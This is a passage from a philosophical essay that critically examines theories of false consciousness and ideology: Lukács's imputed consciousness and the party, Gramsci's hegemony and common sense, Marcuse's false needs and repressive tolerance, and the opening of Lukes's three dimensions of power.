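An imputation can fail at each step of the procedure. It fails if the account of the situation is wrong, for instance if capitalism can provide most workers with secure and rising incomes over the long run. It also fails if people in the same position have conflicting interests. Steelworkers may gain from a tariff that costs car workers their jobs, so no single set of thoughts suits both groups. Lukács (1923), in *Towards a Methodology of the Problem of Organisation*, considers this possibility and says there can be no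 doubt that workers' interests coincide. His main reason is that the *Communist Manifesto* and a resolution of the Communist International, the federation of Communist parties led from Moscow, make sense only if they do. This gives Communists a motive to believe that workers' interests coincide, but it is not evidence that they do.

The third step can also be tested, in a way. One could find workers from several countries and unions who have had the time and the means to study their situation, and see whether their views converge. If they became well informed and still disagreed about socialism, it would be hard to argue that full understanding leads to one conclusion. A defender could always reply that they had not understood enough, but if agreement with Lukács is the only sign of full understanding, we learn nothing about workers from the claim.

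As proof that imputed consciousness is real, Lukács says that it explains why the revolution has taken so painful a path, with so many reverses. In his account, the workers lost because they had not yet reached it. But they might equally have lost because the army was stronger, or held back because they did not want a revolution. He needs cases in which these explanations predict different outcomes, and he supplies none.

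### How the party becomes the bearer

If no worker has the imputed consciousness, it is unclear how it could affect anything. Lukács addresses this in *The Marxism of Rosa Luxemburg*, an essay of January 1921 that he later included in the book (Lukács, 1923). He argues that class consciousness cannot exist merely as a theory or as a demand on people: "The postulate, too, must have a reality." When class consciousness begins to make demands, he argues, it must also create something real that can act in history. He then says that this consciousness takes the form of the party, which he calls its "bearer" a little later in the essay.

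Lukács puts the party there by moving from the claim that class consciousness must take some real form to the claim that this form is the party. He gives no separate argument for the move in this passage, and the move has three gaps.

Perhaps nobody has the consciousness that a class ought to have. Lukács says that a demand that exists only in theory changes nothing, but it does not follow that somebody must embody that consciousness. Similarly, an illness can have a correct diagnosis that no doctor has yet made.

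It is also unclear why the bearer of this consciousness should be a party. Ten months earlier, Lukács had ended *Class Consciousness* with the workers' councils that had sprung up in every recent revolution. He described them as a form that the proletariat's consciousness had long striven to create, and as a sign that the proletariat was close to victory. A party can choose its own members, but workers elected the councils' delegates and could recall them, so a council that claimed to express the workers' considered view had to go back and ask them.

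If a party is the bearer of class consciousness, one still has to say which party. Several Russian parties claimed to speak for the workers in 1917. Lukács suggests two tests. In the essay on organisation, he writes that a fighting party must have a correct theory, because the consequences of a false one would soon destroy it. But a party can also survive for a long time because it has a loyal police force. In the essay on Luxemburg, he says that a party can lead the revolution only after it has fought for and earned the trust of the masses. The second test is much better, because workers can withhold their trust.

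His later essay weakens that test. According to *Technique or Praxis*, Lukács started from a belief in spontaneous revolution, partly taken from the Polish-German Marxist Rosa Luxemburg, and moved gradually towards Lenin's practice. By September 1922, when he wrote on organisation, he thought that large sections of the working class remained under bourgeois influence even in the worst economic crises. He concluded that the party had to organise separately and hold to the highest understanding attainable at the time, because following the views of the average worker would hold everyone back. Its members had to give up their individual freedom and submit to a collective will. He says the party must sometimes reject the immediate wishes of the masses and rely on their seeing that it was right "only after many bitter experiences".

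This principle may be harmless, even admirable, in an opposition party, which can refuse to support a popular war and wait for people to change their minds. But it permits a governing party to overrule people and treat their protests as a stage they will grow out of, so the party can count their agreement in its favour without ever counting their disagreement against it.

Lukács has one piece of historical evidence that the party's insight matters. In 1917 the Bolsheviks, Lenin's party, campaigned for peace, national self-determination and land reform, and won enough support to take power. In Hungary, he points out, an equally spontaneous rising in the countryside in October 1918 was defeated. But the two countries differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't show much about why the outcomes differed. Even if good leadership was the reason, the slogans that worked were ones that soldiers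 and peasants already agreed with. The Bolsheviks' success is therefore evidence that they listened well to what people said they wanted, but little evidence that they knew what workers would want if they understood everything.

### Trotsky and Luxemburg

Two Marxists saw the danger in 1904, long before Lukács wrote. The Russian Social Democrats had split into Bolsheviks and Mensheviks the year before, partly over who could be a member. According to Lukács, the Mensheviks asked members only to accept the party's programme, while the Bolsheviks required them to take an active part in the party's work.

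Leon Trotsky, who had sided with the Mensheviks, attacked Lenin in *Our Political Tasks*. He distinguished a party that educates workers and helps them to act from one that thinks for them and puts itself in their place. He expected this substitution to continue inside the party, with the organisation replacing its members, the Central Committee replacing the organisation, and finally a dictator replacing the committee. Trotsky joined the Bolsheviks in 1917 and helped to build the state that later exiled him under Stalin. His prediction describes the outcome rather well, but civil war and economic collapse also helped to concentrate power, so the outcome does not prove that Lenin's theory of organisation was the cause.

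Luxemburg's essay of the same year, *Organisational Questions of Russian Social Democracy*, concentrates on how a movement learns. Lenin wanted a strong central committee with wide powers over local branches. She replied that the most important new tactics in Russia, such as the mass strikes of 1896, had come from the movement and not from its leaders, and that leaders tend to cling to whatever worked last time. Lenin had said that factory life teaches workers discipline. Luxemburg answered that the obedience an employer drills into people is the opposite of the self-discipline they need to govern themselves. She concluded that a movement learns more by making its own mistakes than by following an infallible committee.

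Trotsky's objection concerns who ends up with power, and Luxemburg's concerns who knows what. Hers is the more damaging to Lukács. If workers' own actions are a source of political knowledge, a party that overrides them loses the information it would need to work out what they would think with full understanding. (The philosopher Isaiah Berlin later made a more general objection to anyone who claims to know people's real will better than they do.)

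Lukács replied to Luxemburg in the essay on organisation. He praised her understanding of mass action but thought she imagined a revolution of workers alone. Peasants, soldiers and shopkeepers would also take part, he said, and they could turn it in either direction. He also denied that the party was a "stand-in for the proletariat even in theory". Sects act for the masses, he argued, but in the long run only the class itself can win or keep what it is fighting for. Lukács was sincerely committed to self-emancipation, but he did not say how anyone could tell that a party had turned into a sect. If the party makes that judgement itself, he has not answered Trotsky's warning.

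### Lukács's defence and self-criticism

The Communist International denounced *History and Class Consciousness* in 1924, as Hudis (2001) notes in *The Dialectic and 'The Party'*. The book's critics included László Rudas, a Hungarian Communist, and Abram Deborin, a Soviet philosopher. Rudas objected that consciousness exists only in people's heads, so a class consciousness that nobody has is a myth.

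In *Lenin*, published the same year, Lukács (1924) held to his position and rejected the view that the masses could educate themselves through action and experience, with only propaganda from the party to help them. He then wrote a long answer to his critics, *Tailism and the Dialectic* (Lukács, 1926), which lay unknown in a Moscow archive until the 1990s. In it he accuses them of "tailism", a term for socialists who trail behind the workers' movement instead of leading it. He argues that the party and other organisations are the means by which workers' actual thinking develops towards what their situation requires, and that imputed consciousness is not a second mind separate from the workers.

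This answers Rudas's charge of myth-making, because people can come closer to a standard even if it exists in no one's head. But the answer helps only if somebody can say where the development ought to lead, and the manuscript does not challenge the party's authority to do so.

Lukács criticised his own account four decades later, in a 1967 preface included in the English translation of *History and Class Consciousness* (1971). He says that by imputed consciousness he had meant the same thing as Lenin's consciousness from outside the economic struggle. But Lenin, he writes, had reached the idea by analysing a practical movement, while in his own book it was a purely intellectual result that only a miracle could have turned into revolutionary action. A party that found a way to turn imputed consciousness into action would still have to show that it knew what workers would think, and it would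 be acting before they had said what they thought.

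## Gramsci on hegemony and divided consciousness

Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937) lived through the same defeats as Lukács but paid far more attention to what ordinary people already believed. He had backed the workers who occupied factories in Turin in 1919 and 1920, and was leading the Communist Party of Italy when Mussolini's police arrested him in November 1926. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he wrote about three thousand pages of notes in captivity between 1929 and 1935. The notes are fragmentary, and they probably call Marxism "the philosophy of praxis" because he had to get them past a censor.

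Gramsci wanted to know why capitalist rule had survived in Western Europe with the consent of so many of the people it exploited. Two months before his arrest, he had observed that the ruling class in advanced capitalist countries had political and organisational reserves that the Russian ruling class had lacked, so an economic crisis did not automatically become a political one. He tried to identify those reserves in much of his prison writing.

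### Consent and force

Gramsci used *hegemony* to mean a ruling group's leadership, based on consent as well as force. Russian Marxists had used the word for the workers' leadership of their allies, and some nineteenth-century Italian writers had used it for winning the nation's consent to the new Italian state. Gramsci combined the two uses and applied the combined idea to any class that rules or hopes to rule.

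Gramsci says in *The Intellectuals* (1949) that a ruling group exercises hegemony mainly through *civil society*, the organisations commonly called private, while the state commands and punishes. Civil society includes churches, newspapers and clubs, and elsewhere he adds schools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that civil society in Russia had been "primordial and gelatinous", so capturing the state gave revolutionaries control of nearly everything. In the West they would first have to win support in civil society, a slow process he compared to trench warfare.

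Pass (2019), in *Reexaminando la Conceptualización de la Hegemonía de Antonio Gramsci*, argues that Gramsci thought hegemony had material roots and coercion behind it, and that the common reading of hegemony as consent alone reduces power to control over ideas. Gramsci's text supports him, since it says that the state disciplines those who do not consent and keeps the means of coercion ready in case consent fails. Workers may keep quiet because they know the police would break a strike, even if they have never seen it happen, so their quiet does not necessarily show that they are content.

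Gramsci says the mass of people consent "spontaneously" (the quotation marks are his) because the ruling group enjoys prestige, and therefore confidence, from its position in production. An employer who keeps a factory open through a slump may well earn some trust from his workers, and they need not be mistaken about anything. A ruling class also gives up some of its immediate interests to keep other groups on its side. Hegemony therefore covers much more than false consciousness.

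### Common sense and good sense

Gramsci finds false belief in what he calls *common sense*, the disorderly stock of assumptions that people in a particular society or class take for granted. The term is not a compliment, as it is in English. *Selections from Prison Notebooks* (Gramsci 2020) describes common sense as a mixture of folklore, religion, old philosophy and scraps of science that nobody has checked for consistency. A farmer might plant by the phases of the moon, buy chemical fertiliser and believe that God gave the landlord his land. Gramsci says that history has left countless traces in such a person "without leaving an inventory", and that the first task of criticism is to make one.

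Gramsci calls the sound part of common sense *good sense*. His example is the expression "being philosophical about it". People use it to advise resignation, but also to advise thinking about what is happening instead of acting on impulse. He thinks the second piece of advice is worth developing.

Much of common sense comes from sources other than the rulers. Gramsci mentions the local priest and the old woman who has inherited the lore of the witches. If the farmer's belief about the landlord comes from such a source, anyone who calls it false consciousness still has to show that the landlord's power sustains it.

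### One conception in words, another in action

Gramsci argues that a subordinate group can hold two conceptions of the world at once, one that it states in words and another that it shows in its actions. He thinks self-deception might explain this contrast in a few individuals, or even in fairly large groups, but not in great masses of people. He argues that the group has borrowed the conception it states from another group, out of submission and intellectual subordination. It believes that it follows this borrowed conception, and in normal times it does. Its own conception is only embryonic, and appears "occasionally and in flashes", when the group acts as a whole.

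A few pages later Gramsci describes the ordinary worker as having "two theoretical consciousnesses (or one contradictory consciousness)". The worker inherited one from the past and absorbed it uncritically. The other is implicit in his activity and unites him with his fellow workers. The conflict between the two can leave him unable to decide or act.

The two passages do not quite agree. In the first, a group's own outlook shows only in exceptional moments, while in the second it is present in everyday work. This affects what counts as evidence of that outlook. On the second version, workers who routinely cover for a sick colleague are already showing solidarity, though they may deny it in their stated opinions. On the first, we would have to wait for a crisis to see what their own outlook is.

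Suppose that the labourers on a large estate always say that the land rightfully belongs to the owner. One spring the owner flees, and within a week they have divided his fields among themselves. A critic who doubted that they fully accepted the owner's title can now cite their conduct as evidence. Lukács offered no comparable evidence. Gramsci treats what people do in abnormal times as evidence against what they say in normal times, so both sides of the comparison come from the people concerned.

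But the division of the fields has other possible explanations. The labourers may never have believed what they said about the owner, which would make this a case of preference falsification. Gramsci says they believed it, but he gives no evidence. To check, we would need to know how they talked when no steward was listening. The anthropologist James Scott later used such private talk to attack the theory of hegemony. Another possibility is that 60 labourers in 100 sincerely accepted the owner's title, and the other 40 led the seizure. The group would then look divided although nobody in it had a divided mind. And some may have taken a field simply because they expected a neighbour to take it if they didn't.

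Gramsci also has to explain why a crisis should reveal what people really think. He suggests that people's real conception of the world is the one in their actions. Yet people do things in a crisis that they regret for years. The crisis in Italy after 1920 also brought out support for Fascism, much of it from the lower middle class. If what a group does in a crisis shows its own outlook, that support has to count too. Gramsci could answer that a group shows its own outlook only when it acts independently, but he would then have to say how to recognise independence without first deciding which outlook is the right one.

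### The churches in the French Revolution

Gramsci's remarks on the churches come closer to testing what people would think if the power over them stopped working. He says a church keeps its followers by tirelessly repeating the same arguments and maintaining a hierarchy of intellectuals who make the faith look respectable. When political events violently break a church's contact with its followers, as in the French Revolution, its losses are "incalculable". He thinks the losses might have been permanent if the break had lasted.

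This suggests that some religious belief depended on constant support from an institution. But Gramsci gives no figures, and people who stop going to church may still believe. By his own account, the old religion had also become difficult to practise, and a new one had appeared in combination with it, so the Revolution did not simply remove one influence and leave people to think for themselves. Some people may have stopped going to church because they no longer had to pretend, and others because they were now afraid to be seen at Mass.

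Even a perfect record of the decline would not show that the faith was false or harmful, since knowledge of long division would also fade if schools closed for a generation. Gramsci evidently doesn't think that needing repetition discredits a belief, because he recommends repetition to any movement that wants to replace the old common sense.

Gramsci also explains sympathetically why people resist new ideas. Someone without much education often meets opponents who argue better than he does. If he changed his mind whenever he lost an argument, he might have to change it daily. So he relies on his group, and on the memory of having once heard good reasons that he can no longer repeat. This is a sensible way to hold a belief, and most educated people hold their views on vaccines or the age of the earth in the same way. It can preserve errors that suit the powerful, but it also helps protect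 people from being recruited by anyone who argues well.

### Two readings of consent

Commentators disagree about what kind of thing Gramsci takes consent to be. Femia (1981), which stresses both "contradictory consciousness" and economic factors, treats it as a psychological state. In passages that Lukes quotes, Femia describes a range of such states. At one end, people have thoroughly internalised the dominant values and feel a deep obligation to the existing order. At the other, they uneasily feel that the order is shamefully unjust but that no other is workable. Femia complains that Gramsci is far from clear about which part of the range he means.

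Only the first end looks like false consciousness in the full sense. People at the uneasy end already know that the order treats them badly, but they believe that nothing else would work. They are making what Leiter calls the Necessity Mistake if that belief is false, and no mistake if it is true.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski explained consent in material terms in 1985. His chapter *Material Bases of Consent* (online edition 2012) opens with Marx's belief that capitalist democracy was too unstable to last. Przeworski attributes its survival to a compromise that the classes must keep renewing. Wage-earners consent when they act as if they could improve their material conditions within capitalism, and this consent matches their real interests. It is also conditional, since neither side will accept losses beyond certain limits. Przeworski sees no need for mass deception, and Lukes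 quotes him as saying that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale".

That last claim is too strong. For centuries patients paid doctors to bleed them, and often died. Przeworski is more convincing about beliefs that people can check for themselves, such as whether joining a union raises their pay. But a worker who gets a rise learns only that she is better off than last year, not whether another arrangement would benefit wage-earners more than the present compromise does.

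The two readings lead to different expectations of what would happen if real wages dropped by 15% in a country where most workers have long supported the existing order.

- If they have deeply internalised its values, most will go on supporting it. They may blame foreigners, bad luck or their own idleness, and their loyalty will depend more on schools and newspapers than on pay.
- If they accept it uneasily, they will complain more, but they will rebel only when they come to believe that something else could work. News of a successful revolt abroad might then matter more than the size of the cut.
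- If Przeworski is right, their response depends on what they can still expect to gain. They may tolerate a temporary cut that pays for new machinery and later rises. They will withdraw their consent from a cut with no prospect of recovery, whatever the newspapers print.

In practice, any outcome would be easy to explain afterwards. If the workers stay quiet, someone on Femia's side can say that they have internalised the order's values, Przeworski can say that the cut did not reach the limit, and somebody else might point to the police. To test these explanations, one would have to set the limit in advance, or compare places with the same pay cut, prospects and policing but very different schools and newspapers.

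Gramsci's remarks on prestige and concessions support Przeworski's reading, and his passage on two consciousnesses supports Femia's. The British Marxist Ralph Miliband takes a sensible middle position in Jacobin's *Counter-Hegemonic Struggles* (2018). He says that hegemony also rests on real concessions such as welfare services, and that it would be a great mistake to regard it purely as mystification. He adds that hegemony's message of equality and opportunity never wins permanently, because daily life contradicts it for most people. Lukes, who used Gramsci's idea in his own theory of power, accepts that material compromise is a major reason any economic system persists.

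The more that workers' consent results from compromise, the better the reason to take it at face value, at least as a judgement on the options they have.

### Organic intellectuals and the modern Prince

Kautsky had expected educated outsiders to supply workers with socialist theory. In *The Intellectuals*, Gramsci rejects the division of labour behind this idea. He says everyone is an intellectual in the sense that everyone thinks and has some view of the world, although only some people have the job of organising ideas. A rising class produces *organic intellectuals*, people from its own ranks or closely tied to its work who make the class aware of what it does and could do. The capitalist class, for example, produced engineers and economists. *Traditional intellectuals*, such as priests, hold roles that date from an earlier social order, and they think of themselves as independent of any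 class.

Workers could produce organic intellectuals too, and Gramsci thought that his newspaper in Turin had begun to help them do so. This partly develops Lenin's view, since Lenin also wanted the party to erase the distinction between workers and intellectuals among its members. But Gramsci differs from him on what intellectuals should teach. They should start from common sense, make people's existing thinking more critical, and take their problems from contact with ordinary people. He contrasts this approach with the attitude of a cardinal who reportedly told an English visitor that the miracles of St Januarius were an article of faith for the people of Naples but not for intellectuals.

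Gramsci also gives disagreement more weight than Lukács does. He says the real test of an ideology's rationality is whether masses of people take it up. In his view, if a group of supposedly worthy men cannot win the consent of the majority, they are either inept or unrepresentative of the nation's interests. He attacks what he calls organic centralism, in which a group forms around an "infallible bearer of truth" and holds to its doctrine even when events seem to disprove it. The group's leaders assume they serve the interests of the people they rule, and that the people "must" therefore consent.

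The difference becomes less clear when Gramsci turns to the party. He calls it the "modern Prince", after the ruler in Machiavelli's *The Prince*, because it has to unite a scattered people in a common will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his party as having a mass of ordinary members, a leadership with great powers of discipline, and a layer between them that keeps the two in contact. Members may discuss a decision before the party makes it, but they must obey it afterwards. Gramsci says that new ideas can at first come from the mass only through an élite, and that the masses can hold a philosophy only as a faith.

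If so, mass support is a poor test of whether the party is right. A party that wins followers by repetition and keeps them by discipline has shown only that it can organise. The Catholic Church had done the same for centuries, and Gramsci did not accept its doctrines. He expects history to eliminate arbitrary ideologies "pretty rapidly", but the Church's long survival suggests either that Catholicism was not arbitrary or that arbitrary ideologies can last a long time.

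Despite all this, Gramsci still differs in part from Lukács, because his party has to listen and fails by his own standard if people do not come over to it. But he gives people no way to make it listen. In a note on representative government, he says that in some non-parliamentary systems (his editors think he meant soviets) consent does not end with the vote, and that the system presumes it to be "permanently active". Elsewhere he would leave the search for new truths to the free initiative of specialists, but he also imagines academies that select which of their ideas become public. A worker who had changed her mind about the party would need some way to say so between elections, and in these notes the leaders decide how far that freedom goes.

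## Marcuse on false needs

Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher who taught in the United States, argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that workers' rising standard of living was itself a means of control. He rejected the view that workers were being sensible when they supported capitalism because it kept making them better off. According to Jacobin's *What Herbert Marcuse Got Right — and Wrong* (2021), he was trying to explain why capitalism had proved so resilient.

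Marcuse still thought that most people lived a life of toil, but the typical victim in his book is a satisfied consumer. A worker and his boss watch the same television programme and go to the same resorts, and a typist is as attractively made up as her employer's daughter. Marcuse concludes that people at the bottom now share the needs that keep the existing order going, not that classes are disappearing. He says they "find their soul in their automobile", and in their hi-fi sets and split-level homes.

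Marcuse's consumers need not be wrong about anything in their own lives, unlike the widows of Singur, who may have been wrong about their health, or Marx's wage worker, who was supposedly wrong about what the wage paid for. Marcuse calls the consumers' way of life good, much better than before, and says that their identification with it is real. In his view, they fail to see that a society this productive could free everyone from most of their toil, and that their comfort depends on other people's misery.

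Marcuse was describing a boom, and Fitzgerald (1985), in *Human Needs and Politics*, points out that his picture of shared affluence did not fit the high unemployment of 1984. If prosperity keeps people quiet, we need another explanation for when they stay quiet in a slump.

### What makes a need false

Marcuse defines false needs as those "superimposed upon the individual by particular social interests in his repression", and says they perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. His examples include most of the prevailing needs to relax, to have fun, to consume as the advertisements suggest, and to love and hate what others love and hate, as well as the need for stupefying work that is no longer necessary. He thinks only the vital needs, which are food, clothing and housing at the level a society can attain, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

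The definition covers both where a need comes from and what it does. A social origin can't be enough to make a need false, because Marcuse thinks society shapes every need above the biological level, including the true ones. He cares whether the interests behind a need gain from repressing people. Bad effects aren't enough either. The need for a home can keep someone in a miserable job to pay the rent, but Marcuse plainly doesn't think that need is false.

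People may feel a false need strongly, and Marcuse grants that satisfying it may be "most gratifying". But he denies that such happiness deserves protection if it stops people from recognising what is wrong with their society and how they might change it. He calls the result "euphoria in unhappiness". For example, an office worker may love the television programmes she watches every evening. On Marcuse's view, her need for them is false if they mainly help her recover from a pointless job, and if recovering each night is what lets her bear the job for another twenty years.

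To show this, one would have to establish that the job is pointless, that somebody gains from her doing it, and that without television she would object. Marcuse cites no study of actual viewers or buyers when he defines false needs. He answers the objection that he overrates the media by saying that the conditioning starts long before radio and television, so people come to them already "preconditioned". He may be right, but this makes his theory harder to test, because we could no longer learn much by comparing households with and without television.

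### The circle

Marcuse asks what tribunal could claim the authority to decide which needs are false. He answers that individuals must decide for themselves, "but only in the last analysis", once they are free to give their own answer. As long as others indoctrinate and manipulate them, their answer is not their own. Yet he also says that no tribunal can justly decide for them. Together these claims form a circle:

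1. Only free people can say which of their needs are false.
2. People are not free while false needs control them.
3. To become free, they must first become conscious of their servitude, which means seeing that some of their needs are false.
4. Nobody else has the right to settle that question for them.

People would therefore have to be free already in order to become free. Marcuse recognizes this difficulty and asks how people who have been the object of effective domination could create the conditions of freedom "by themselves", but he leaves the question open.

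A change in circumstances might break the circle without a tribunal. In the book's second chapter, Marcuse calls automation the great catalyst of industrial society. If machines did nearly all the necessary work, people would have free time to develop a life of their own, and a society based on exploiting wage labour could hardly survive. This resembles Marx's expectation that workers would learn from changes in their situation. But three years later, in *The End of Utopia* (1967), Marcuse was less hopeful. He wrote that new technology will probably serve repression where people feel no need to abolish alienated labour and even need to go on working when society no longer requires it. On this later view, automation can't break the circle, because people must want freedom before machines can help them get it.

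### A taste that survives the discovery of its origin

Suppose a man wants a new car every two years because he learned from carmakers' advertisements as a boy that an old car was a sign of failure. At forty he reads the advertising agency's memos and learns how the agency did it. He also calculates that he works 300 hours of overtime a year to pay for the cars. He is annoyed, thinks it over, and still wants the next car.

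This need looks false by Marcuse's definition, because an outside interest implanted it and it adds to the man's toil. One could object that the carmakers only wanted his money and did not care whether he was repressed. Marcuse says that false needs "continue to be what they were from the beginning", however much a person identifies with them, so learning about the memos should not change whether the need is false. But he also says that individuals must ultimately decide which needs are false, once they are free to answer. A man who knows where his desire came from and what he gives up for it is surely freer to judge it.

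Marcuse could reply that the man has seen through one advertising campaign but is still conditioned in other ways. This is a fair point, but Marcuse would then have to say what it would take for the man's answer about his own needs to count. If he would have to live in a liberated society first, nobody alive today can give an answer that counts, and Marcuse concedes nothing by letting individuals decide "in the last analysis".

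The strength of the man's desire does not show whether his need is false. Christian Bay, a Norwegian-born political scientist whom Fitzgerald discusses alongside Marcuse, thinks that needs induced by advertising can become as compelling as authentic ones. A craving for nicotine can be just as compelling. The man's choice after a year of driving an old car and having the 300 hours to himself would be more informative. If he goes back to the overtime, the memos are a poor reason to call his need false.

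If the advertisements had taught him to like a particular brand of cola, the taste would have much the same origin, but the drink would add almost nothing to his toil, so Marcuse's definition would give little reason to call the taste false. A need's origin is a reason to examine it, but most of the case against the need has to come from the harm it does.

### Educational dictatorship

In discussing the Soviet Union, Marcuse considers whether someone else could free people if they cannot free themselves and new technology won't do it for them. In an *educational dictatorship*, people who claim to know what is good rule others until they have taught them to govern themselves. Marcuse finds the idea in thinkers from Plato to Rousseau and calls it "easily ridiculed but hard to refute". Its defenders at least admit that poverty and ignorance prevent people from governing themselves. And if slaves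 have learned to be content as slaves, it seems their liberation must come from outside and above.

Marcuse then gives two reasons against educational dictatorship. First, its defenders cannot answer the old question of who educates the educators, or prove that the educators know what is good. Second, the slaves must be "free for their liberation" before they can become free, which he takes to be the point of Marx's principle that workers must emancipate themselves. The only excuse he finds for such a dictatorship is that its risks may be no worse than those existing societies already run, and he calls this excuse weak.

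Fitzgerald treats educational dictatorship as Marcuse's own solution and quotes these pages as evidence, but leaves out the paragraph in which Marcuse appeals to Marx against it. The chapter as a whole does not support Fitzgerald's reading. But Marcuse's reason for rejecting the dictatorship makes his argument circular again, because it requires people to be free before they can become free.

### "Repressive Tolerance"

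A year later he came much closer to the position that Fitzgerald attributes to him. In *Repressive Tolerance* (1965), Marcuse proposed withdrawing freedom of speech and assembly from groups that promote aggressive policies, armament, or discrimination by race or religion, and from groups that oppose extending public services, social security and medical care. "Liberating tolerance", he wrote, would mean intolerance of movements from the Right and toleration of movements from the Left, and it would apply to words as well as deeds. He openly called this censorship. He would have exempted art, private religion and most science, but not research on deadly weapons, and he acknowledged that no existing government would carry out the proposal.

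The claim that people have false needs does not lead to this conclusion by itself. Marcuse's argument rests on five premises:

1. Free discussion deserves protection because it helps people to find the truth, which it can do only if they think independently.
2. Most people in affluent societies do not think independently, because prosperity and concentrated media have shaped their needs and even the meanings of their words.
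3. Those who do think independently can tell in advance, on empirical grounds, which movements would reduce misery and which would increase it.
4. Society is in a permanent emergency, so it is too dangerous to wait until harmful speech leads to action.
5. Silencing the harmful movements would help the majority to think for themselves.

The argument for censorship relies on false needs only in its second premise, so someone could accept everything in *One-Dimensional Man* and still reject the censorship by rejecting the first premise. They could argue, for example, that people are entitled to a say in how they are governed whether or not their opinions are independent.

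Marcuse supports the third premise with a historical hypothesis that revolts from below, such as the English civil wars and the French, Chinese and Cuban revolutions, brought progress, while violence by ruling classes did not. But only a few years before he wrote, a famine under China's revolutionary government had killed tens of millions of people, and hardly anyone in the West knew how bad it had been. This gives us reason to doubt that intellectuals can calculate a movement's effects in advance.

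Marcuse's evidence for an emergency is the rise of the Nazis. He says that if democrats had withdrawn tolerance when the future Nazi leaders began their campaign, mankind would have had a chance of avoiding Auschwitz and a world war. This is a serious argument for stopping a movement that is preparing for violence, but it doesn't justify silencing people who oppose public medical care.

Marcuse says that everyone who has learned to think rationally and autonomously is qualified to decide. He calls this "the democratic educational dictatorship of free men", and admits that under present conditions it would include only a small number of people. He also says that systematic censorship of this kind could come only from large-scale pressure amounting to an upheaval. That would presuppose the change he wants to bring about, so a public willing to adopt his policy would hardly need it.

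In a 1968 postscript, Marcuse argued that restraining the Right would make the political contest fairer, because the Left could not afford equal access to the mass media. He denied that he wanted a dictatorship of intellectuals and said that the alternative to the present system was a struggle for real democracy. But he also said that political privileges for the intelligentsia might be no worse for society than the existing rule of politicians, generals and businessmen. He admitted that his proposal presupposed the goal it was meant to achieve, and said he had done this deliberately to combat the belief that society was already tolerant. The argument about money is the postscript's best, but it mainly supports giving the Left more airtime, which would not require silencing anyone.

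### MacIntyre's objection

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre published a short book attacking Marcuse in 1970. In a passage that Fitzgerald quotes, MacIntyre questions how Marcuse acquired the right to say what other people's true needs are, and asks, "How has he escaped the indoctrination which affects others?" The more thorough the indoctrination is supposed to be, the less likely any particular critic is to have escaped it. Feeling sure that one has escaped is no proof, because a well-indoctrinated person would feel equally sure.

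MacIntyre had already attacked the case for censorship in a 1969 review for The New York Review of Books. He argued that the purpose of tolerance is rationality, not truth. A rational person may hold many false beliefs but can make progress by stating them in a way that lets others refute them. People who silence their opponents lose this way of finding their own mistakes. His example was Soviet Marxism, which he thought had atrophied because the state protected it from criticism. He concluded that nobody can liberate people from above, and that Marcuse underrated most people as they are.

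A review of MacIntyre's 1970 book, also titled *Herbert Marcuse*, calls it "a stinging polemic" in which MacIntyre finds Marcuse mistaken in all his key positions. Marcuse has a better reply to the question about indoctrination than MacIntyre's attack suggests.

Marcuse can say that nobody needs a special right to call a need false. A doctor who smokes may be right that her patients should give up cigarettes, and they can judge her reasons without asking how she arrived at them. Marcuse judges needs by the best development of all individuals that the available resources allow, and he insists that these resources can be calculated. Suppose economists found that 25 hours of work a week would feed, clothe and house everybody at the present standard, while most people worked 40. Anyone could check the figures, whatever they thought of Marcuse.

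Marcuse can also say that others share his standard. Parekh, in *Utopianism and Manicheism*, finds that Marcuse assumes that human life is worth living and derives from this everyone's right to a full life. According to Cohen, in *Critical Theory*, Marcuse thought that the ends he took from philosophy expressed ordinary human hopes.

This is a good answer to the charge that Marcuse had no right to make the diagnosis. It is less helpful for needs beyond the vital ones, because a calculation can show that people could work 25 hours a week but not that they are wrong to work 40 and live in bigger houses. The answer also assumes that ordinary people can follow the calculation and recognise their own hopes in the standard. If they can, their answers should count despite any indoctrination, and Marcuse has no good reason to decide what they may hear. Otherwise, he still has to explain how he can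 follow the calculation and judge the standard when they can't.

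## Lukes on the three dimensions of power

Marcuse offered little that a survey or case study could have refuted. Lukes also thought that power can shape what people want, but in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) he tried to make the claim testable. The 2005 edition reprints the essay with two new chapters, so its page numbers cover both versions.

Lukes's essay was part of a debate about who ran the United States. In the 1950s the sociologist C. Wright Mills described a national "power elite" at the top of business, government and the military. Floyd Hunter described a similar elite in a city of half a million people, a small group that controlled spending on health and welfare and kept public discussion to subjects it approved of. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied in 1958 that neither man had tested his claim against a range of actual decisions.

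### Dahl: who wins

Dahl's intuitive idea of power was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He argued that to prove a ruling elite exists, one must identify a definite group, take a fair sample of important decisions on which it disagrees with others, and show that the group regularly gets its way.

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl applied this approach to New Haven, Connecticut. He studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations, and recorded whose proposals were adopted, whose were rejected and who vetoed the proposals of others. He treated the people with the highest proportion of successes as the most influential. These were different people in each field, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. He also thought voters had indirect influence, because politicians had the next election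 in mind.

This approach looks for open conflict, and it takes people's interests to be the policy preferences they show by taking part in politics.

Lukes calls this view of power *one-dimensional*. He objects that it counts only the questions that reach a decision. Suppose a city council votes on forty housing matters in a year and the landlords lose twenty of them. Their success rate is 50%, even if every councillor is too afraid of them to propose rent control. Dahl concluded that any dissatisfied group in New Haven could find a spokesman, but Lukes points out that Dahl had studied only groups that got a hearing.

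Dahl knew that power involved more than winning votes. On page 27, Lukes quotes Dahl's remarks that leaders "also shape preferences" and that schools had subjected almost the entire adult population to some degree of indoctrination. But counting wins and losses does not measure either of these influences.

### Bachrach and Baratz: what never comes to a vote

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power has a second face. People also exercise power when they limit political decisions to issues that are fairly harmless to them. Bachrach and Baratz took from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider the idea that every political organisation has a bias, because it brings some conflicts into politics and keeps others out.

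Bachrach and Baratz used the word *nondecision* for a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. A nondecision can stop a demand before anyone voices it, or before it reaches the council. If the demand becomes policy anyway, officials can still wreck the policy when they carry it out. They described how Baltimore's mayor and business leaders deflected black residents' demands by making certain appointments and setting up task forces on poverty.

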